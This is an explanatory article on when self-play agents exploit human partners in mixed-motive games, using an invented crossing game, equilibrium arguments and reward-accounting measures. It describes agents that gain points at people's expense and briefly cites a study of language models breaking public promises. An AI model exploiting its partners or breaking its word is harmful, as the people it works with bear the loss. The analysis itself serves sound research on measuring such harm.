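# Exploitation of human partners by game-playing agents: what a reduced human reward shows about a policy

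## What does it mean for a game-playing agent to exploit a human partner?

In research on game-playing artificial intelligence, an agent exploits a human partner when the agent earns more, and the person less, than the players in some comparison pairing would have earned. Most of the worry about this comes from self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing copies of itself. Self-play produced programs that outplay the best humans at chess and Go. It needs no human data, so a program can finish its training without ever playing with a person. In a game where both players could do well, an agent trained this way could score highly with people because the people score badly.

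A low score for the person may be a sign that the agent is unsuited to human partners, but there is little evidence on how reliable that sign is. A direct test would pair an agent trained by self-play with real people and record both players' scores. Few studies do all of this. Some replace the people with a human proxy (a model or recording of human play), and some report only the agent's score or the team's.

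### Policies, returns and self-play

An agent, in this field, is a program that observes the state of a game and acts in it. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. The game pays out rewards along the way, which are just numbers, and a player's total over the whole game is that player's return:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step and r_T the reward at the last. Murphy's book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the agent's goal as the policy with the highest expected return ("expected" because chance and the other players also affect the total). The return does not include the other player's rewards, so training gives them no weight unless a designer adds them.

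"Human reward" means the human player's return, as the rules of the game score it, and "combined reward" means the agent's return plus the human's. Neither measures how the person feels about the game, and points can differ even from what the person is playing for. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, had one participant control a pedestrian and another a vehicle, both heading for the same crossing, and paid people according to their final ranking on accumulated points. A participant who helped a partner score well could therefore slip down the ranking, so the two were closer to rivals for money even though they shared an interest, in points, in not crashing.

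Self-play is easiest to picture in chess. Murphy describes the board as a pair of lists, one for the player's own pieces and one for the opponent's. Swapping the lists lets the policy that chose White's move choose Black's. The learner can then treat the opponent as part of the environment and train as if there were only one player. The method is attractive because, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, the co-player improves along with the agent, and the pair can progress from random moves to skilled play on simulated experience alone. In practice, designers often also train the agent against older copies of itself so that it does not fit too closely to its latest version.

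### Three kinds of game

How much harm an agent can do to a partner depends on how the players' rewards are related.

In a zero-sum game, such as poker played for money between two friends, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so each player benefits from the other's mistakes. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small decision tree in which the agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the human picks the wrong branch.

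A common-payoff game gives all players the same reward. Two people carrying a sofa up a staircase are in roughly this position, since the sofa reaches the top for both of them or for neither. In such a game, the same kind of mistake hurts every player. In the game tree Carroll and colleagues draw for this case, the agent expects the human to take the best branch, which would give a reward of 8. The human takes another branch, and both get 1.

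Most everyday interactions fall into neither class. They are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Traffic is the standard example. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) describe a driver who wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic and another who would make room, but only if the first keeps moving and does not stop in the gap. Neither wants a collision, but each would rather the other waited. Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict is rare even among abstract games. If two players have two choices each and rank the possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the vast majority contain some common interest. They also found that machine learning researchers had given games of conflict a disproportionate share of their attention, which is one reason so much of what they knew about self-play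 came from chess, Go and two-player poker.

### A change in two returns

Exploitation needs a comparison. Write A and H for the returns of the agent and the human in the pairing under test, and A₀ and H₀ for the returns of the players in the same two seats in a baseline pairing, such as two humans. The agent exploits the human when

A > A₀ and H < H₀.

An agent exploits a human partner only if the human's return falls and the agent's rises. An agent whose return does not rise when the human's falls is a bad partner but has gained nothing, and if the agent's return rises while the human's holds steady, nobody has lost anything. Intent is not required, because an agent can meet both conditions without representing the other player as a person.

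Whether an agent has exploited a person depends on the baseline used for comparison, so a charge of exploitation needs to state its baseline. A hypothetical scenario from *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024) illustrates this. An agent and a person stand on either side of an obstacle that only the agent can move. The agent can push the obstacle to the person's side, walk through and take a coin, or it can pull the obstacle back and let the person have the coin. Suppose it takes the coin. If the baseline is a helpful agent, the agent has gained a coin and the person has lost one, which fits the definition of exploitation. If the baseline is the person alone at the obstacle, the person has lost nothing, because they could not have reached the coin anyway.

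Yang and colleagues report a result that roughly fits the pattern expected from exploitation. They trained one agent only on its own task score, then entered it in a round-robin against nine other policies, with 1,000 games per pairing. Its own average score was relatively high and the combined score notably lower, and they conclude that the agent did well mainly at its opponents' expense. The study includes only one part of a direct test, the two players' scores. The opponents were programs, and the agent had trained against a pool of frozen models, not copies of itself. Crashes, which also lowered the agent's own score, may explain some of the reduction in the combined score. In training, the agent's estimated collision probability settled at around 0.15, against about 0.05 for a version also rewarded for considerate behaviour.

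### What exploitation is not

The term "exploitation" is useful only in mixed-motive games, where the agent could have done well without the person doing badly. Taken literally, the definition also says that a chess program exploits everyone it beats, if the baseline is two evenly matched humans, because the program's return is higher and the person's is lower. But in a zero-sum game the person's loss follows from the program's gain, so it shows only that the program is better at chess. People who play chess have also agreed to a contest in which somebody loses.

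Exploitation cannot happen in a common-payoff game, because both players receive the same return, but the team can still do badly. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait, and deliver the soup, and every delivery gives both players 20 points. In one of their examples, the efficient plan is for the human to add an onion to a half-full pot while the agent fetches a dish for the soup that is ready. The human goes for a dish instead. An agent that assumes its partner plays optimally expects the human to turn round, so it keeps heading for a dish too. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with themselves and drastically worse with a human proxy. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people. Although the study tested self-play agents with live human partners, the shared score can show only that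 a team failed, not that one player gained at the other's expense.

Exploitation of a human partner concerns what an agent takes from the partner it actually has, whereas "exploitability" concerns what an ideal opponent could take from the agent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) defines the exploitability of a policy in a zero-sum game as how much the best possible counter-strategy would win beyond the game's minimax value, the result when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock is as exploitable as a player can be, because an opponent who throws paper wins every round. A player who picks among the three throws at random, with equal odds, is not exploitable at all. Even very strong players can be exploitable. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play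 and far outplays human professionals. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs can beat the adversary.

"Exploitation" also has a more general meaning in the study of learning. A learner has to divide its time between exploration, which is trying actions whose results it does not yet know, and exploitation, which is repeating the action that has worked best so far. A program choosing among slot machines faces this trade-off even though there is no other player to take advantage of. I do not use the word in this sense below.

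### Human-incompatible policies

A human-incompatible policy does well with the partners it trained with but produces poor outcomes with human partners. Researchers look for such policies by testing an agent with partners it did not train with, a method called cross-play.

One common source of the trouble is convention. Many games can be played well in several ways, provided that everyone expects the same one, and a convention is whichever of these ways a group has settled on. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give language as the clearest case. Let copies of an agent develop their own signals from scratch in a cooperative game, and they will almost certainly not arrive at English. The agent may communicate perfectly with its copies and still be useless to an English speaker. Cornelisse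 and colleagues make a similar point about driving. An agent whose only instruction is to reach its destination safely may learn to get there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. (Their own experiments train by self-play but test on replayed recordings of human traffic, and the recorded drivers have no returns to compare.)

Being human-incompatible is different from exploiting people. We judge whether a policy is human-incompatible by comparing how it does with copies of itself and with people. To judge whether it exploits people, we compare a pairing with a baseline and see who gained. The *Overcooked* agents are human-incompatible but exploit nobody. A policy can also exploit people without being human-incompatible. For example, a bargaining program trained on thousands of human negotiations to predict when people tend to give in would gain a lot at the expense of the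 people it met because it fits them so well.

The definition of incompatibility also leaves unclear whose outcome has to be poor. If a low return for the person is enough, then a self-play agent that scores well with copies of itself and exploits people is human-incompatible by definition. If "poor" means a low combined reward, or a low return for the agent itself, then the same agent might not count as incompatible, since it and the person could together be earning the maximum total reward the game allows.

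### The crossing game

A small invented game illustrates these distinctions. Two players reach a narrow crossing at the same moment, and each chooses Go or Yield without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists Player 1's return, then Player 2's.

| | Player 2 goes | Player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 goes** | −100, −100 | 100, 50 |
| **Player 1 yields** | 50, 100 | 40, 40 |

The scores are close to those in the pedestrian and vehicle game of Yang and colleagues, where both players start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed. The first to cross gets another 50. A crash wipes out both scores and deducts 100 points from the vehicle and 150 from the pedestrian. The invented game removes the deduction for changing speed and makes the two players equal.

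The players' interests partly agree. Both want to avoid a collision, and both do better when exactly one of them goes than when both wait. Even the player who yields gets 50 if the other goes, but only 40 if both wait. They disagree over who should go first, since going first is worth twice as much as letting the other pass. The payoff table doesn't settle this, because the players are interchangeable and the game has more than one equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only their own).

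The game resembles Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face, but the pair does best under different conditions. In Murphy's version of Chicken, both drivers get 6 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The pair therefore does best when both swerve, with 12 points in total against 9. At the crossing, two players who both yield get 80 points in total, while the pair gets 150 if one yields and the other goes. Because one player has to take priority for the pair to do well, an unequal score in a single round is not a sign of exploitation. It is suspicious if a person gets 50 round after round while the agent gets 100. Even then, whether this counts as exploitation depends on the baseline, since two people who took turns would average 75 each and two who always yielded would get 40 each.

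## Why can training against copies of itself produce a strategy that costs people?

An agent that trains by self-play becomes good at earning points from its own copies. How well that skill transfers to people depends on the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is safe for the agent against any opponent. But in a mixed-motive game such as the crossing game, the agent can learn a strategy that earns points only because its copies have learned to give way.

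### The training loop

Training starts with a policy that acts roughly at random. The program puts this policy in every seat, plays a batch of games, and records each seat's observations, actions and rewards. It then compares the return that followed each action with the return the policy usually gets from that position, and makes the action more probable if it did better than usual or less probable if it did worse. The program then puts the updated policy in every seat and repeats the process. Cornelisse and colleagues ran such a loop for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, with a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road.

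The same policy plays every seat, but each update treats the other seats as fixed. An action becomes more probable if it raised the return of the seat that took it, regardless of its effect on the others. Training can settle only at an equilibrium, where no seat can gain by changing its own play alone.

Self-play training may also never settle on one policy. In rock-paper-scissors, if a policy plays rock too often, its copy does better by playing paper, which then makes scissors the better choice, and so on. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the general result for zero-sum games whose only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that the players choose at random with fixed probabilities. Simple self-play circles such an equilibrium, and only the average of the policies over time converges to it. Outside zero-sum games, no training procedure reaches an equilibrium in every game.

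### What an equilibrium guarantees

Suppose that self-play does reach an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. Write u(x, y) for the agent's expected return when it plays strategy x and its opponent plays y, so that the opponent's return is −u(x, y). Call the equilibrium (x\*, y\*) and the agent's return there v. The opponent cannot gain by leaving y\*, so

−u(x\*, y) ≤ −v for every y.

Changing the signs gives

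u(x\*, y) ≥ v for every y.

By playing x\*, the agent therefore gets at least v on average against any opponent. No strategy guarantees more, because an opponent who plays y\* can hold the agent to an average of v or less. Game theorists call x\* a maximin strategy because it maximizes the agent's worst-case average payoff.

The value is also the same whichever equilibrium the training finds. Suppose (x′, y′) is another equilibrium, with value v′. Then u(x\*, y′) is at least v by the argument above, and at most v′ because the agent cannot gain by leaving x′. So v is no greater than v′, and by the same reasoning in reverse, v′ is no greater than v, which makes them equal. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, checked this on small games with several equilibria, all of which could be computed exactly. Against an optimal opponent,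 the equilibria gave the agent the same return to within 0.0001. The choice among them mattered only against fixed opponents who were not playing an equilibrium.

This is why a program can train without people and still beat them. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, learned an online strategy game with no human demonstrations. Over two months, it ranked first on the public one-against-one ladder and beat the strongest human players. The study tests a self-play agent against real people, and each result gives both players' outcomes, but one player has to lose each game.

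The guarantee protects only the agent. The person's return is −u(x\*, y), which is at most −v by the same inequality. If the two seats are equal, v is 0, so the person can at best break even on average, and anything they lose through a mistake goes to the agent. In the zero-sum game tree from Carroll and colleagues, the agent planned for 3 points, the least it could get, and received 7 because the human's mistake gave it another 4.

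In the common-payoff tree, the agent planned for a payoff of 8, which was the most it could get and depended on the human picking the best outcome. The human made a mistake, and both players got 1.

The derivation's change of signs fails outside zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, an opponent who cannot gain by changing strategy cannot hurt the agent by doing so either. In other games, a partner can make a move that lowers both players' returns, and people make such moves by accident or out of habit. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives an example in which two players each choose a or b and get 1 point each if they match. If one agent learns a by playing copies of itself and another learns b the same way, both get perfect scores in training but no points when they play each other.

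### Solving the crossing game

The crossing game has two pure equilibria, in which neither player randomises. In one, Player 1 goes and Player 2 yields. Player 1 would drop from 100 to 40 by yielding instead, and Player 2 would drop from 50 to −100 by going instead. The other equilibrium is the same with the players swapped.

There is also a mixed equilibrium. Let p be the probability that the other player goes. A player's expected return is then

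Go: −100p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 200p

Yield: 50p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 10p

A player is willing to randomise only if the two expected payoffs are equal, which happens at p = 60/210 = 2/7. Each player then earns an average of 300/7, or about 42.9, per round. They crash in about 8% of rounds and both wait in about half.

Neither kind of equilibrium protects a player as it would in a zero-sum game. Against a partner who always goes, an agent that also always goes gets −100, and one that goes with probability 2/7 earns only about 7.1. The safe strategy is to go with probability 1/21, which earns 42.9 on average whatever the other player does. But two players who both use it are not in equilibrium, since each would do better by going more often.

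Self-play does not stay at the mixed equilibrium if the policy can see which seat it occupies. At the start, both seats go about half the time. Going then earns 0 on average and yielding earns 45, so both seats learn to go less. Suppose that at some point, by chance, seat one goes 30% of the time and seat two 25%. For seat one, going now earns 50 and yielding 42.5, so it goes more. For seat two, going earns 40 and yielding 43, so it goes less. The gap widens until seat one always goes and seat two always yields. A different run of luck would have produced the reverse. (If the policy could not tell the seats apart, both copies would have to act alike, and the same updates would pull them back towards 2/7.)

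Now suppose a coin toss gives one player a small head start in each round, without changing the payoffs. A natural rule is that the player with the head start goes first. Each seat then gets 100 in half the rounds and 50 in the other half, an average of 75. If the player in seat one always goes first instead, seat one gets 100 every round and seat two gets 50, but the policy plays both seats, so it still averages 75 per seat. Both rules are equilibria and give the pair 150 points a round, the most the game allows, so the returns used in training don't indicate which rule people use.

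People seem to use something like the head-start rule. Yang and colleagues recorded 3,456 crossings between human players, and the player whose starting position and speed gave them an advantage tended to pass first. When the starting conditions were identical, the vehicle was more likely to pass first than the pedestrian, who stood to lose more in a crash.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports behavior close to the seat-one rule. Language models played 50 rounds of a game in which two players want to attend the same event, but one prefers the opera and the other football. When the models answered without reasoning first, eleven of the twelve pairings of different models settled mostly or entirely on the opera, which the player in seat A preferred. It did not matter which model sat there, and the model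 in seat B had correct information that football would give it a higher payoff. The opera was also the first option listed, so the order of the options may explain the result as well as the seat does. These models had not learned the game by self-play, and no people took part.

### Separate runs, separate conventions

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, tested whether self-play settles on different conventions in different runs. They trained groups of ten agents to move around a grid of streets, with a reward of +1 for each destination reached and −5 for hitting another agent. In some of the 20 runs the agents learned to drive on the left, and in others on the right. Agents earned high returns within their own group and lower returns when moved into a group that drove on the other side.

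One way to reduce such clashes is to forbid conventions that rest on arbitrary labels. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) credits a training method called Other-Play with removing these conventions. In the crossing game, however, this would remove the human rule as well as the seat-one rule, because the head start has no effect on the payoffs. An agent needs some information about people to tell the two rules apart.

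Lerer and Peysakhovich found that an agent may need only a few recorded moves from a group to fit in with it. They added a term to the training objective that favours policies under which those moves are probable. In the traffic game, 20 recorded moves, two from each driver, were enough to get the agent to drive on the same side of the road as the group. An agent that only copied the recorded moves, with no self-play, did not learn to drive well.

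In the second game, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and can send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go there. There are at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible codes, and speakers and listeners from separate training runs did badly together. A modest number of recorded moves again fixed most of this. Copying those moves was enough on its own for speakers, who only had to match three goals with three symbols, but not for listeners, who also had to find their way to the landmark.

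The conventions in these two games were about equally good, so the only problem was a mismatch. In the third game, a version of the Stag Hunt, one convention was better than the other. Each agent can collect plants for 1 point, or both can step on a stag together for 5 points each, but an agent that reaches the stag alone gets nothing. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt together in any run, because hunting is not worthwhile while the partner is still learning. An agent that trained with recorded moves from hunters did learn to hunt with them, and it scored more than two self-play agents that had trained together.

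These experiments include self-play but no people. The existing groups were also made up of programs, and no program could gain from a clash. A driver on the wrong side of the road, for example, loses along with everyone else. Lerer and Peysakhovich left games with partly conflicting interests to future work.

### Putting a person in the other seat

Unlike the traffic game, the crossing game has a conflict of interest. Suppose an agent that learned the seat-one rule meets a person who expects the player with the head start to go. If seats and head starts are assigned at random, four situations are equally common.

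| In seat one | Has the head start | What happens | Agent's return | Person's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | Agent goes, person yields | 100 | 50 |
| Agent | Person | Both go | −100 | −100 |
| Person | Agent | Both yield | 40 | 40 |
| Person | Person | Person goes, agent yields | 50 | 100 |

Each player averages 22.5, while two people who both used the head-start rule would average 75 each. The agent is human-incompatible, but it has not exploited anyone, because its own return has fallen as much as the person's.

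That changes if the agent always sits in seat one, for example because it always drives the car and the person is always on foot. A person who sticks to the head-start rule now crashes in half the rounds and averages −25, while the agent averages 0. Once the person realises that the agent never stops, their best reply is to yield every time, since 50 is better than −100. The agent then gets 100 a round and the person gets 50. The combined reward is still 150, the same as for two people who average 75 each, but the agent has gained 25 points and the person has lost 25, so both conditions for exploitation hold.

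In self-play, the same policy played both seats, so its gain in seat one offset its loss in seat two. When a person plays seat two, that person alone bears the loss.

The agent's reward does not include its partner's points, but adding them would not help in this game. Taking turns and going first forever both give a combined return of 150, so an agent rewarded for that total would have no reason to prefer taking turns. The omission matters more where an agent can gain a little by making others lose a lot. The self-play drivers of Cornelisse and colleagues reached their destinations in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for a version trained to stay close to human driving. The reward counted for more the sooner it came, and the agents were not penalized for holding up other traffic.

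The choice of convention seems to have mattered in that study too. The slower version had the same reward for driving, plus a penalty for departing from a model of human driving built from as little as 30 minutes of data. Its objective had no term for courtesy, but Cornelisse and colleagues, judging from videos, say it kept larger gaps, did not cut in, and yielded at intersections. Since the other road users were recordings, the comparison cannot show how much the agents' driving would have disadvantaged anyone.

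Another cause is that the copies have learned to yield. By the end of training, an agent in seat one has met almost no partner who failed to yield, so going looks safe. In a longer game, where there is time to brake, the agent would get little practice at braking late. Agents in cooking games show the same dependence on familiar partners. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that one team's score fell from 18.5 with its own members to 3.0 with unfamiliar programs.

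These causes call for different remedies. Recorded human moves could steer an agent to the head-start rule, and practice with partners who do not yield could teach it to stop. But neither makes the agent give weight to its partner's return in games where the two players' returns conflict.

### Harm without a target

In self-play, all of an agent's training data come from games between copies of itself, so it does not learn to look for human weaknesses. A move that works only against a typically human mistake earns no reward in training unless the copies make the same mistake. The copies make many mistakes early on, but later updates correct the ones that copies can exploit. For example, the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to throw at random, which only breaks even against a person who always throws rock.

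An agent can learn to look for weaknesses if its training partners have them. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), the agent's training partners included simple learning programs. The agent makes such a program more cooperative and then exploits it, but returns cooperation when it plays a copy of itself.

The always-go agent goes because going earned it points in training when its copy yielded. It has not learned to target people. It gains from them only because they would rather lose 25 points than crash, and it would act the same way towards a partner who did crash. The person still loses points, and a designer who looked only for signs of targeting would miss that loss.

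### Different ideas of fairness

In the crossing game, taking turns is an obvious fair solution because the players are interchangeable. Many situations have no such solution. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study a game in which three defensible ideas of fairness lead to different choices. Two players want to go to the same concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they split up, they get nothing. Someone who wants the largest total will choose Bach, and someone who wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible will choose Stravinsky. Someone who wants to maximise the product of the two average returns will toss a coin that both players can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average.

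*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, reports the returns in a repeated version of the game. Agents trained together to maximise their total return earned 3.97 and 1.01. Agents trained together with a penalty for inequality earned 2.00 each. When an agent of one kind was paired with an agent of the other, both earned 0, because each kept going to its own concert.

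The problem also arose without any stated principle of fairness. The draft tested an algorithm called LOLA, in which each learner takes account of how its behaviour changes what the other learns. Partners trained in the same run earned 2.69 and 1.34 on average, while partners from different runs earned 1.30 and 0.70. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has a single obvious form of cooperation, agents from different runs cooperated without difficulty. Both papers report both players' returns, but all the players were programs trained in pairs.

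Stastny and colleagues then let agents switch to another principle of fairness when they noticed their partner following it. This prevented most of the failures, but an agent that accepts either principle ends up following whichever one its partner insists on.

The same could happen to a person. An agent that always chooses Bach, in the seat that gets 4, might be paired with a person who would accept either concert. The person goes along and gets 1. If the baseline is two people who settle on Stravinsky and get 2 each, the agent has gained 2 points and the person has lost 1. This is exploitation, even though the combined reward has risen from 4 to 5. If the person is as stubborn as the agent, both get nothing. The stubborn person loses more than the accommodating one but isn't exploited, because the agent loses too.

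### When self-play carries over to new partners

Self-play also works well in some games that are not two-player zero-sum. Programs based on it have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker, where the minimax argument does not apply. But DORA, a self-play program for the seven-player board game Diplomacy, did well against copies of itself and poorly against human-like agents. MacQueen and Wright looked for a property of games that would explain the difference.

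A strategy's vulnerability measures the risk. It is the return the strategy earned in training minus the return it gets from the worst partners it might meet. In the crossing game, an agent that always goes while its copy yields earns 100 in training and −100 with the worst partners, so its vulnerability is 200. The copy that yields earns 50 in training and 40 with the worst partners, so its vulnerability is 10.

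In games with three or more players, copies that learn together can also come to coordinate through their shared history, much as drivers coordinate through a traffic light. An agent that leaves the group keeps its habits but loses the shared history that coordinated them with the other players' actions.

MacQueen and Wright prove that vulnerability stays low if the game meets two conditions. The game must split, at least approximately, into separate contests between pairs of players, in each of which the two returns add up to a constant. (Game theorists call a game that splits into pairwise contests a polymatrix game.) Call the largest error in this approximation δ. In addition, whenever the players are near an equilibrium of the whole game, no player should be able to gain more than a small amount, γ, by changing strategy within any one of the pairwise contests. With n players, a strategy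 learned by self-play then has a vulnerability of at most

(n − 1)γ + 2δ.

A small game that splits perfectly into pairwise contests shows why the second condition is necessary. Players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack Player 0, who can relax or defend. If Players 1 and 2 attack each other, Player 0 can relax, and nobody gains by changing strategy alone. But a Player 0 that has learned to relax through self-play loses to both opponents if they attack it instead.

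To test the idea, MacQueen and Wright trained strategies for a three-player version of Leduc poker, a simplified game with eight cards. On average δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which puts the limit on vulnerability at about 0.026. Their calculated limits averaged 2.5 times the largest loss they found when strategies from separate runs played together. Both δ and γ were much higher in a toy version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, where self-play strategies are highly vulnerable. They conjecture that full-scale multiplayer poker resembles Leduc, at least in the part of the game that good players reach. All the partners in these tests were also programs trained by self-play.

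The crossing game is far from meeting the first condition. The two returns can add up to anything from −200 to 150, so any constant-sum version of the game must change at least one payoff by at least 87.5 points. The theorem's bound on the loss is then at least 175 points, which is too loose to guarantee much.

Even in games that meet the conditions, the theorem limits only the agent's losses, not those of a person who plays against it. Because the pairwise contests are constant-sum, the person loses whatever the agent wins in their contest.

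## How do the two players' rewards reveal exploitation?

To find out whether an agent has gained at a person's expense, a study needs both players' returns and a baseline for each. The changes to report are:

ΔA = A − A₀ (the agent's return)

ΔH = H − H₀ (the human's return)

ΔC = ΔA + ΔH (the combined reward)

Any two of the agent's reward, the human's reward and their combined reward determine the third, but one alone doesn't show whether the agent is exploiting the human. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of more than 50 multiplayer games for testing learning agents, uses the average return of the agents under test as its main score, which rises if they exploit the other players. The combined reward would not work across the whole suite, because it is always zero in a zero-sum game. The suite's designers suggest also measuring whether the other players' average return falls when the new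 agents join, as a possible sign of how those agents would affect people.

The signs of the changes give six patterns.

| Pattern | Agent's return | Human's return | Combined reward | Exploitation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain | Up | Up | Up | No |
| Agent gains more than the human loses | Up | Down | Up | Yes |
| Pure transfer | Up | Down | Same | Yes |
| Agent gains less than the human loses | Up | Down | Down | Yes |
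| Both lose | Down | Down | Down | No |
| Agent gives way | Down | Up | Any | No |

The combined reward can rise, fall or stay the same when an agent exploits a person, so it cannot identify exploitation by itself. It rose, for example, with the agent that insisted on the Bach concert. The human's reward always falls under exploitation, but it also falls when both players lose.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a study of language models that break public promises, classifies the broken promises in a similar way, partly by whether the group ended up better or worse off than if everyone had kept their word. In some of the games, the measure of group welfare has only two values. In one, a disaster happens unless somebody volunteers, and welfare is 1 if anyone does and 0 if nobody does. Such a measure doesn't show who bore the burden of volunteering.

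### When some people do not yield

In the crossing game, take an agent that always goes, and a person who fails to yield in a fraction q of the rounds, whether by mistake or out of stubbornness. Both players get −100 in those rounds. In the rest, the agent gets 100 and the person 50. Their average returns are

Agent: 100(1 − q) − 100q = 100 − 200q

Person: 50(1 − q) − 100q = 50 − 150q

Pair: 150 − 350q

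The baseline is two people who share priority equally and get 75 each, or 150 together.

| q | Agent (change) | Person (change) | Pair (change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (+25) | 50 (−25) | 150 (0) |
| 0.1 | 80 (+5) | 35 (−40) | 115 (−35) |
| 0.3 | 40 (−35) | 5 (−70) | 45 (−105) |

At q = 0 the combined reward stays at 150, so it does not show the transfer at all. At q = 0.1 the agent still gains points, but the person loses eight for each one. At q = 0.3 both players lose points.

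The agent gains only if 100 − 200q is more than 75, so q must be below 0.125, or one crash in eight rounds. The person earns less than the baseline at every value of q. Their loss is largest in the last row of the table, where the agent is not exploiting them, so the size of a person's loss is a poor guide to whether the agent has gained from it.

The agent's policy is the same in every row. Whether it exploits someone depends on how that person responds, and an average over many people can hide this. If half the participants in a study always yield and the other half fail to yield 30% of the time, the agent averages 70 and the participants average 27.5. Both figures are below 75, so both players appear to lose, even though the agent exploited half of the participants.

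Showing that the agent gained is also much harder than showing that the person lost. At q = 0.1, the agent gets either 100 or −100 in each round, with a standard deviation of 60, and the person gets 50 or −100, with a standard deviation of 45. If the baseline is known exactly, the person's loss of 40 points is more than two standard errors from zero after six rounds. The agent's gain of 5 points takes 576 rounds to reach two standard errors. A small study with human participants could easily establish the loss and leave the gain uncertain.

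### Transfers and shared losses

At q = 0.1, the person loses reward in two ways. In the 90% of rounds without a crash, the agent gets 25 points more than the baseline and the person gets 25 less. In the 10% with a crash, both get 175 less. Averaged over all rounds, the unequal division moves 22.5 points from the person to the agent, and crashes reduce each player's reward by 17.5, so the agent ends up 5 points above the baseline and the person 40 below it.

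Any pair of changes can be broken up like this if the two scores are on the same scale. Let

S = (ΔA + ΔH) / 2

T = (ΔA − ΔH) / 2

so that ΔA = S + T and ΔH = S − T. S is a change that both players share, and T is a transfer from the person to the agent. The agent exploits the person when T is greater than the absolute value of S. If the shared change is a larger loss than the transfer, the agent ends up losing too, and if it is a larger gain, the person ends up gaining.

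In bargaining games, a person's low reward can come from exploitation or from failed negotiations, which usually leave both sides with nothing. Suppose two people typically get 6 points each. One agent always reaches a deal, with 7.2 points for itself and 4.8 for the person. Another agrees to 6 points each, but a fifth of its negotiations fail, so both sides average 4.8. The person averages 4.8 with either agent, but only the first agent exploits them. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports both players' points with and without failed negotiations for a real bargaining task.

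Averaging only over successful deals makes the agent look more generous than it was, because people tend to reject the worst offers. A study should report the rate of agreement next to the division of the points.

### Choosing the baseline

Work on defining harm also needs a comparison. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm relative to a default action or policy, which the analyst has to choose. The paper gives no general method for choosing it, and compares the choice to deciding which treatment a new treatment should be measured against. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead uses a default level of utility, which is also complicated to choose.

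The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the crossing game. A player can secure an average of 42.9 points whatever the other player does. If that is the default level, a person who always yields and gets 50 has not been harmed. But that person gets 25 points less than each of two people who take turns.

Two humans playing each other are the natural baseline if the agent will take a person's place, as a self-driving car does. But people make mistakes, which can lower the baseline. If two people shared priority equally but crashed in 20% of rounds, they would average 40 points each. An agent that always went, paired with people who always yielded, would then raise its own return by 60 points and the person's by 10. People may also behave differently when they know their partner is a program, in which case some of the change comes from that knowledge rather than from the agent's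 policy.

Pairing people with an imitation agent, a program trained to copy recorded human play, removes this second problem if participants know equally much about both partners. Any difference in people's returns then comes from how the two programs play. The comparison still depends on the quality of the imitation, because a clumsy imitator that crashes a lot gives people a low return and makes the new agent look less exploitative.

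Comparing an updated agent with the previous one can show whether the update helped, but it can't reveal a fault that both versions share. Suppose the old agent always went and people failed to yield to it 10% of the time, so it averaged 80 points and they averaged 35. The new agent also always goes, but it speeds up earlier, so people see it coming and always yield. The returns rise to 100 and 50. Both players have gained, but the agent gets 25 points more than a person would in its place, and its partner gets 25 less than they would with a person.

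### Seats and scales

Each role needs its own baseline if the game treats the roles differently. In the pedestrian and vehicle game of Yang and colleagues, crashing in every tenth game lowers a pedestrian's average reward by 15 points but a vehicle's by only 10. Without separate baselines, a researcher who compared a human pedestrian with an agent driving the vehicle would blame the agent for a difference caused by the rules.

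Averaging over seats can also conceal a transfer. With the seat-one rule, the agent and its partners all average 75 over the two seats. This average is a fair summary if every person spends equal time in each seat, but it doesn't show the loss to people who are always in seat two.

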